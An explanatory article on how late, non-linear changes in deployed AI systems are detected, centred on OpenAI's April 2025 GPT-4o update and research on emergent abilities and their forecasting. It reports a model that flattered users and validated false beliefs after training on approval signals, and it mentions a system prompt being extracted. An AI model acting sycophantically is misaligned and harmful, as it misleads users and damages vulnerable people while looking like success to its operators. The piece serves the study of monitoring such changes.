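# Detecting late, non-linear qualitative changes in deployed AI systems

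## What a late, non-linear change is, and why it goes unnoticed

Companies keep changing AI systems such as chatbots after release, and people keep finding new uses for them. Usually the answers get only a little better or worse. Occasionally, a system starts to do a different kind of thing, or to affect people in a different way, and days or months pass before its users or operators notice. Work on detecting such changes draws on machine learning, the statistics of quality control and the social sciences. An update that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 illustrates most of the difficulties, and OpenAI has described it in unusual detail.

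### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT users talked to GPT-4o unless they chose another model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which described the update as a combination of several changes, meant among other things to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data.

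These changes affected the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may reward correctness, another safety, and another what users like, and the weight engineers give each one shapes the resulting model. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

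Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, in which the model answers a fixed set of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that this one felt slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

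*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a sharper account of this decision. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, people sensed the change and managers relied on the metrics.

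The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) recounts that by the weekend users were complaining in public about inappropriate praise. OpenAI watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back fully to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

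The fault lay in the training, but outsiders who tried to work out the cause looked to the system prompt, the only part of the system the public could get at. A hacker had extracted the prompt before and after the fix, and the old version contained the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". Fortune (2025) reported his comparison as a possible explanation. Willison (2025), a programmer who published the two texts side by side, first presented the old wording as the cause. He then added a correction saying that OpenAI had since denied this phrase was to blame and that other observers reported it had been there much longer.

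### The terms, applied to the case

A *qualitative change* is a change in what kind of thing a system does, not only in how well it does it, such as flattering users instead of informing them. A *non-linear change* is out of proportion to its cause, so a small change in the cause produces a large change in the effect. The *threshold* is the value of the cause past which the effect rises steeply. OpenAI's early assessment of the April update describes this pattern. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy by weakening the primary reward signal that had held it in check.

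A made-up example shows how testing changes one at a time can miss such an effect. Let x be the total pull of the new signals towards flattery, and let the primary signal pull the other way with a strength of 1. Let the share of flattering answers be 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − 1))), which stays near zero while x is well below 1 and climbs steeply around 1. An update contains three changes that each add 0.4 to x. An engineer who tests any one of them alone (x = 0.4) finds flattery in 0.25% of answers, which looks harmless. Two together (x = 0.8) produce flattery in 12% of answers. All three (x = 1.2) produce it in 88%, whereas adding up the three separate results would predict less than 1%.

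The April version of GPT-4o may have been the last step in a gradual change rather than a sudden jump across a threshold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic, and kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Telling a gradual change from a jump requires a *baseline*, a record of normal behaviour to compare later behaviour against, and OpenAI's launch process had none for sycophancy. *Drift* is any movement away from the baseline, fast or slow, in the system's behaviour or in how people use it.

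The *change point* is the moment when the process that produces the observations changes, and the *detection delay* is the time, or the number of observations, between the change point and the alarm. If the alarm was OpenAI's conclusion on 27 April, the delay was three days if the change point was the start of the rollout on 24 April, or about a month if it was the March version. The delay was longer still for the effect on vulnerable users. Altman and other executives received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, but OpenAI did not estimate how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania until after August, when it analysed a sample of conversations.

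### Three places where a change can arise

Which tests can find a change depends on where it arises. Some changes arise when a developer trains a larger model with more data and computing power, and the new model can do something its predecessors failed at. The model already has this ability when it is released, so a test before release can find it if somebody thinks to test for it.

Changes also arise when a provider replaces one version of a model with another under the same product name, as with GPT-4o in April. Business customers can guard against this to some extent by using a dated endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model to outside programs), which should always lead to the same version, but even that may fail. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a GPT-4o endpoint dated August 2024 as the evaluator in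 an experiment on AI agents that adapt themselves to feedback. The measure of coupling averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight identical runs in June. The researchers checked that the protocol and endpoint were the same and inferred a silent update. This inference is based on sixteen runs and OpenAI has not confirmed it. A fault in the grading could also have produced the zeros.

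Finally, the change can be in how people use a model that has itself stayed the same. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from April was that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. The same flattering sentence does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a spouse than to someone polishing a cover letter. A daily test with fixed questions would detect a swapped model but miss this change, because the model would still answer those questions as before.

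It is hard to tell a change in a model from a change in how people use it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. To measure the trend over time, they had to rely on conversations that users had rated, over 500,000 of them from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10% but rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The timing suggests a change in the model, but the rise took several months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden increase at release. A shift towards riskier topics does not explain the rise either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users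 may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different users may have started rating conversations. *Who's in Charge?* leaves the cause open, and these data probably could not settle it.

### Why such changes come to light late

The most obvious reason a late change goes unnoticed is that nobody measures the property that changes. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, yet no launch test checked for it. Adler, who had once worked on safety at OpenAI, concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests. After launch, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Sycophancy could have been tested, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation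 for it in 2022. OpenAI later built its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, where lower is better, and a fall of 69% to 75% in early tests on real traffic. Because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training the new model, some improvement on such a score was to be expected, so the figures from real traffic are stronger evidence.

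Averages can also hide a severe change that affects few conversations. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort users' beliefs about reality, though not necessarily actual distortion, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Suppose a company grades 10,000 conversations, of which 90% normally have sound answers, and an update reduces that share to 10% among the one in a thousand conversations it affects. The overall figure falls from 90% to 89.92%. Chance alone moves a figure from a sample of that size by about 0.3 percentage points, nearly four times as much, so the drop would not stand out. Yet among the ten affected conversations, the number with sound answers has dropped from nine to one. An analyst can see this only by looking at those ten separately, which requires knowing beforehand which ten to pick.

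A small percentage of a large user base is still many people. In OpenAI's sample from after August 2025, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, or 1.2 million people on the same base. OpenAI says emotional dependency is hard to measure, partly because it is rare.

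Users see only their own conversations. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether he was right to quarrel with his brother, and is told that he was, can't know what it would have said a month earlier or what it would have told his brother. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that such affirmation is hard to verify against any external truth, and that it can even take the form of disagreement, as when a user admits to having done something wrong and the model replies that he did what was right for him. Suppose a model used to side with the user in 40% of such quarrels and now does so in 60%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, one person would need about 95 conversations before the change and 95 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing, and few people have that many quarrels.

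A provider that pools its users' conversations has that many within moments. Public forums also pool experience, but more slowly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, shows that for two releases, including GPT-5, reactions from roughly the first nine days correlated well with the full results (0.73 and 0.78). But forums collect what people find worth posting, which in April 2025 meant the absurd examples. The more conspicuous version was withdrawn within days, and hundreds of millions of people went back to the milder one from March.

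A change can also go unnoticed for longer because the people it affects may like it. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot came away about 25% surer that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends. Yet across the study's experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic replies more and rated them higher. Sharma and colleagues found that users in real conversations gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the conversation had disempowerment potential, and also when they had visibly adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways they often came to regret. Users have to notice a problem before they can regret it, and those who have adopted a false belief haven't noticed one.

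To an operator who watches approval and return visits, this kind of change looks like success. If the operator also trains on approval, as OpenAI did in April 2025, the next version will probably go further in the same direction. The change's popularity then makes it hard to undo. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it in February 2026, 641 days after its release. By then, 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides and other harms were before a California court. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* attributes both the users' devotion and the harm to the way the model built emotional bonds by mirroring and encouraging users.

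### Five views and three questions

Researchers disagree about where to look for these changes. Some hold that new abilities appear abruptly once a model passes a certain scale, so testing smaller models provides little warning. Critics answer that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models, and that a finer measure shows a smooth, predictable rise. Engineers and statisticians who monitor deployed models want to ask the running system the same questions repeatedly and raise an alarm when its answers depart from the baseline. Others read large samples of real conversations, because a fixed set of questions covers only what somebody thought to ask. Still others measure users and society directly, because a model's effects on people can change while the model stays the same.

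These views differ on whether anything measurable changes before the behaviour does, whether tests before release reveal how the system will behave in use, and who is able to see a change and obliged to act on it.

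## The case that abilities appear abruptly past a threshold

Developers have long improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text. They measure training compute in FLOP (arithmetic operations) and track progress with the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). As compute grows, the loss falls so regularly that developers can forecast it before training. According to the view described here, individual abilities instead stay near zero over a wide range of compute and then rise steeply, so a provider that switches to a larger model may give its users abilities that nobody had seen before.

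### The evidence of 2022

The classic statements of this view date from 2022 and concern models that are now obsolete. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model's loss can be predictable while its specific abilities come as a surprise. This is possible because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in a million belongs to the answer of a three-digit sum, and a larger model cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The overall loss then falls by 0.0000049, too little to see on a graph, even though the model has learned to add. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average of a season.

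*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most researchers still use this definition. Performance on tasks that require such an ability stays near chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance.

The best-known example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 in eight sizes. The smallest version has 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and took 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. The version with 2.7 billion took 21 times as much, but Ganguli and colleagues report that no version below 6 billion parameters got even 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at the 13-billion version, or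 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Between that version and the largest, compute grows 14-fold and accuracy tenfold, which is roughly in proportion. The curve looks abrupt because of the long flat stretch before the threshold, where extra compute seemed to bring no improvement.

The Word in Context test shows how such a flat stretch can mislead people. A model is given two sentences that share a word and must classify whether the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla at about 5 × 10²³. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google then trained PaLM with much the same architecture, and its largest version beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next smaller PaLM had used 2.9 × 10²³, so the ability could have appeared anywhere in an almost ninefold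 range of compute. Because curves like this one have few points, a rise that looks vertical may only reflect the gap between two models.

To find out how common such jumps were, researchers turned to BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors. Its organisers proposed a measure called *breakthroughness*. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) restates the formula. With the models ordered by size, breakthroughness is the difference between the best and worst scores, divided by a typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). The result is negative if the best score came from the smaller model. If six models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, every step is 10 and breakthroughness is 50/10 = 5. If they score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50, the median step is 1 and breakthroughness is 50. A companion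 measure, *linearity*, uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median, so one big step counts heavily. Linearity is 5 for the steady series and 2.4 for the sudden one.

Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by eye instead. Of 210 tasks, they labelled 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as flat, meaning that no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these labels. The two methods sometimes give different results. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), lists a periodic table task as having high breakthroughness, whereas Wei and colleagues had labelled it as smooth. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and the share was relatively low for arithmetic, the famous example. Even setting aside the objection that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps, a developer could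 not have used the list to predict which ability would come next.

### A jump inside a single training run

Looking inside models as they train gives better evidence that abrupt change is real. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on when it processes the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found that one circuit forms suddenly and the models' behaviour changes at the same time.

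The circuit continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. One of their examples is the name "Dursleys" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, which the model reads as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "leys". It works in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. The first "leys" in the passage now carries the information that "urs" preceded it.
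2. When "urs" comes up again, a head in a later layer, the *induction head*, searches for a token that carries this record. It finds the earlier "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next.

This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the model can continue patterns that never occurred in its training data. It also makes some predictions worse. In the same passage, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears, and a model with induction heads gives "Potter" a lower probability there than it did before the heads formed.

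Olsson and colleagues measured *in-context learning*, or how much a model gains from having more text to go on, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. The gap was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there until the end. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and even the overall loss curve had a visible bump there, the only one in training.

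The researchers intervened on the models to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only form at the same time. Single-layer models never form induction heads, because the circuit needs two heads in succession, and they never show much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could form the circuit, in-context learning appeared. Switching off the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker. It rests mainly on induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same time, with as few as 15 snapshots per training run, and the researchers had no results from switching off heads in their full-scale models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later found the same coincidence in a controlled setting, where the loss suddenly dropped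 to near zero and accuracy reached 99.99% as the circuit formed.

This is good evidence that a network can change qualitatively within a short time. It is weaker evidence for thresholds in scale, because every model with at least two layers showed the jump, and all of them ended up with about the same 0.4 nats regardless of size. In large models the jump came perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training, long before anyone could have used the model. Few other abilities have been explained this well. Berti and colleagues argue that the convincing cases of emergence are those where researchers can point to an internal mechanism, and they note that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested by that standard.

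### Why two runs of the same size can differ

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect jumps during training with thresholds in scale. They used Pythia, a family of small public models with copies saved throughout training, and studied ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The ten runs differed in their *random seed*, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence of digits, but only some runs at the smaller sizes did. The successful runs learned the task at widely different points in training, although larger models learned it earlier on average.

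In each case the probability of the right answer rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, just as a few attention heads settled into a useful pattern. The researchers then imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from after the jump on the copy from before it. The earlier copy could now do most of the task, so the lack of those patterns had limited its performance.

These results suggest how a threshold in scale can arise. The right pattern takes a random amount of time to form, and training stops after a set number of steps. In small models, training often ends before the pattern forms, while in large ones it rarely does. The tasks were tiny, each a single prompt with one correct next token, and the models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, so nobody knows how widely the explanation applies.

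Zhao and colleagues studied how this randomness affects scaling curves. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, and others failed almost completely. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one particular size.

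A made-up example shows why this matters when reading a scaling curve. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. The average score rises modestly, from 39% to 56%, though each individual model scores either 5% or 90%. But developers usually train only one model per size. With one run at each size, this same trend has a 36% chance of appearing as a leap from 5% to 90%, a 48% chance of appearing as no change, and a 16% chance of appearing as a drop from 90% to 5%.

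Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model. They took Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained it further with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the training runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached about 25% or more. The split also appeared in the loss on the questions, which falls with partial progress, so a harsh scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation.

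These results only partly support the threshold view. The addition task had a real threshold, since no run succeeded until the model had three layers, and at that depth the successful cluster appeared all at once. But most runs succeeded only at a larger size, so a developer with a single run per size would probably have put the threshold too high. For a deployed system, the most important finding is that size alone doesn't determine what a model can do. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ altered the outcome as much as redrawing all the weights. A provider that retrains a model at the same size and on the same data may therefore get one that differs in kind from its predecessor. Nobody has tested this on the largest commercial models, since training one of them hundreds of times would cost far too much.

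### A current case: ARC-AGI-3

In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, among the tasks with flat performance. Scores on its latest successor, ARC-AGI-3, have shown one of the steepest rises on record. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI system in small game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal, so the system has to find out both by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's new model reached 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A *harness* is the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember.

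Those three numbers show that a test result can be badly out of date within four months, which is reason enough to repeat tests. They don't show what caused the rise, so they don't establish that models crossed a threshold in the spring. In a controlled scaling curve, the researcher varies compute and holds everything else fixed, as OpenAI more or less did with the eight sizes of GPT-3. The models here come from two companies, with different training data and methods, and their results are plotted against time instead of compute.

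The harness can also greatly affect scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tripled its score without further training when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next and compress its history when it grew too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a harness with similar features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra reached 96.7% on this harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the Standard harness. Many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness, and so presented a change of harness as a leap between models.

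The scale also bends the curve. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score for a level depends on how many actions the system needs compared with a skilled human, and the ratio is squared. A system that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. To see how much of the rise this could explain, imagine systems that finish every level with the same efficiency throughout. Scores of 0.50%, 30.16% and 62.7% would then correspond to 7%, 55% and 79% of human efficiency. Squaring makes the low start look lower, but most of the climb between March and July would remain. (Real systems fail many levels outright, so these percentages are only a rough guide.)

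### What the view asks of monitoring

If abilities can appear between one test and the next, a developer should test often and on a schedule fixed in advance, rather than wait for signs of change. The three leading developers set such schedules in their first safety frameworks, the documents in which a company states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set the interval at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further tuning.

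GPT-3's arithmetic illustrates what testing at such intervals would catch. The version that solved 80% of the sums used 14 times as much compute as the version that solved 8%. A developer who started from the smaller version and tested at every fourfold increase in compute would have tested once between the two, at 9.2 × 10²² FLOP. A sixfold interval would also have given one test in between, and a twofold interval would have given three.

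Triggers set at fixed multiples of compute can miss new abilities because, as Wei and colleagues stressed in 2022, the threshold for an ability is not constant. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had not, perhaps because of better training data. Teaching models to follow instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another team soon managed it with 11 billion. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model's character through new reward signals in the last stage of training, and probably would not have set off a compute trigger. A change of harness, like the one that tripled OpenAI's score, needs no training compute. Triggers based on time cover some of these cases, but the April update to GPT-4o came about a month after the March version, well within a three-month interval.

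The later frameworks rely more on judgement. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the other interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements, and its February 2026 rewrite centres on recurring Risk Reports. OpenAI's April 2025 version dropped the fixed multiple and ties testing to planned releases and to increases in capability that the company judges to be substantial. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions call for regular tests, and for additional ones when a model seems exceptionally more capable than its predecessors.

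A rule based on substantial increases in capability is more flexible than a compute rule, and it can cover a new harness or training method that a compute rule would miss. But a company can only react to an increase that some test has detected, and on the threshold view, the dangerous increases are those that existing tests miss. Google DeepMind tries to address this by setting an alert level below each dangerous threshold, so that a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous. That works if scores climb slowly enough for a test to fall between the two levels. With an alert at 20% and a danger level at 60%, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have scored below the alert level on addition, and the next model in the series would have scored above both levels.

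## The case that the jump lies in the measure and can be forecast

GPT-3 would have skipped the alert level because its score on addition stayed near zero before it climbed. A different score might have given a warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers, while the models improve steadily. If so, a developer with a finer measure could forecast when a new ability will appear.

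### How steady improvement can look like a jump

The argument starts from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α on each token of an answer, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If a researcher credits an answer only when all L tokens are correct, and errors on different tokens are independent, the answer receives credit with probability p^L.

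The same arithmetic applies to a task with 50 steps that all have to go right:

| Chance that a step succeeds | Expected failed steps out of 50 | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |

The expected number of failed steps falls tenfold from the top row to the bottom, while the chance of finishing the task rises more than a hundredfold. Counting failed steps therefore shows steady progress, but counting finished tasks shows almost none for a long time and then a leap. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. A model may correct a mistake, or build on it and get everything afterwards wrong.

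A multiple-choice question can also produce a jump, even though it has only one step. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. With two options, if the model's probability for the correct one rises from 49% to 51%, its score goes from 0 to 1. The *Brier score* changes gradually instead. It adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. In this example it falls only from 0.52 to 0.48.

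Small tests make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that finishes 0.5% of tasks has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks.

### The tests on arithmetic and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, the models' scores jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the scores improved smoothly. With a larger set of questions, every model did better than chance even on the strict score, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

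They also reviewed published BIG-bench results. More than 92% of the cases labelled emergent used either exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. When they switched from the multiple-choice score to the Brier score for LaMDA, a Google model family, its jumps disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in vision models by changing how they scored them. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as their size increased. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly. Transformers that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly.

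The arithmetic test is the most convincing because it changes the score but keeps the same outputs. The vision tests show that a score can create a jump, but not that scores created the jumps in language models. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench results used those two scores. Berti and colleagues also object to the study's use of the breakthroughness formula to pick out possible jumps. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is below the study's cutoff, although the rise from 20% to 90% looks like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported jumps are mirages, not that language models never change abruptly.

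### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If small models already have a trace of an ability, a researcher can measure it and extrapolate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, do this by repeated sampling. In their method, PassUntil, a model answers the same question repeatedly, and each answer is checked, until it has given one or two correct ones. One success in 20,000 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 0.005%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. Hu and colleagues expect the success rate to follow exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is model size and α is positive. If it does, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log N is a straight line, which a researcher can extend to larger models.

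Hu and colleagues used results from models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast those of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they forecast a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%. Some of this accuracy was probably luck. The same procedure was off by 3% on HumanEval for a second series of models and by 19% on a task of guessing films from emojis. A simpler fit that did not treat each question separately was off by 9% on the first HumanEval result. The forecasts also extended only to models 1.6 times the size of the largest one in the fit, with about 2.6 times its compute.

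On five of eight further tasks, success accelerated faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues could fit these curves afterwards but did not forecast them. They prove that a chain of steps cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits the whole chain's success. They suggest that a model contains several circuits that can each solve the task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. If so, we may learn little from measuring small models about the circuit that will matter later. Hu and colleagues call their check of this idea superficial. Each of the eight tasks also had only 20 questions.

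Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid training new models altogether. They work with public ones:

1. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks.
2. They looked for a few underlying dimensions that account for the scores. Three dimensions explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%.
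3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that links a model's position on these dimensions to its score on a harder task.

Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. It forecast performance on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled as emergent, much more accurately than a curve based on training compute. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts remained accurate, which is better evidence than a good fit to models that already existed.

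With so many models, there are points all along the steep part of the curve, where a single family might have none. But some of the weaker models already did slightly better than chance, so the fit included the start of the rise. The method also needs the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so it is most useful just before release, when a developer can run cheap tests to estimate the results of expensive ones. If a later result falls far from the estimate, the model or the test deserves a closer look.

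Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried to forecast a rise in performance using only models below the threshold where it begins. They studied 56 models on tasks including MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions with four options each, and sorted the questions by how well small models did on them. As models got larger, they first got worse and then better on hard questions. On easy ones they improved, slipped back and improved again. Below the threshold these changes roughly cancelled out, so average performance stayed flat even though performance on both hard and easy questions was changing.

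One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the lowest probability, 18%, to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question didn't include the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks negation does worse on this question than one that guesses at random.

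Wu and Lo's forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, fits separate curves to the easy and the hard questions, extends both past the threshold, averages them and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU it predicted the coming rise, which a standard S-curve fitted to the same small models missed. This test was easier than a real forecast because Wu and Lo located the threshold by eye in the full data, including the large models, and chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the pattern. The method has been demonstrated only on multiple-choice questions.

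Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that after fine-tuning on examples of a task, performance began to rise in less capable models, meaning those with a higher pre-training loss (the loss at the end of general training). With more examples, it began to rise at a still higher loss. They describe performance as A × max(E − L, 0) + B, where L is the pre-training loss, A the slope and B the score from guessing. Performance stays at B until L falls below E, then rises linearly as L falls further.

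To make a forecast, they fine-tune copies of a small model on different numbers of examples, D, and fit the formula E = k(log D)^a + C to the results. They then lower D in the formula to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

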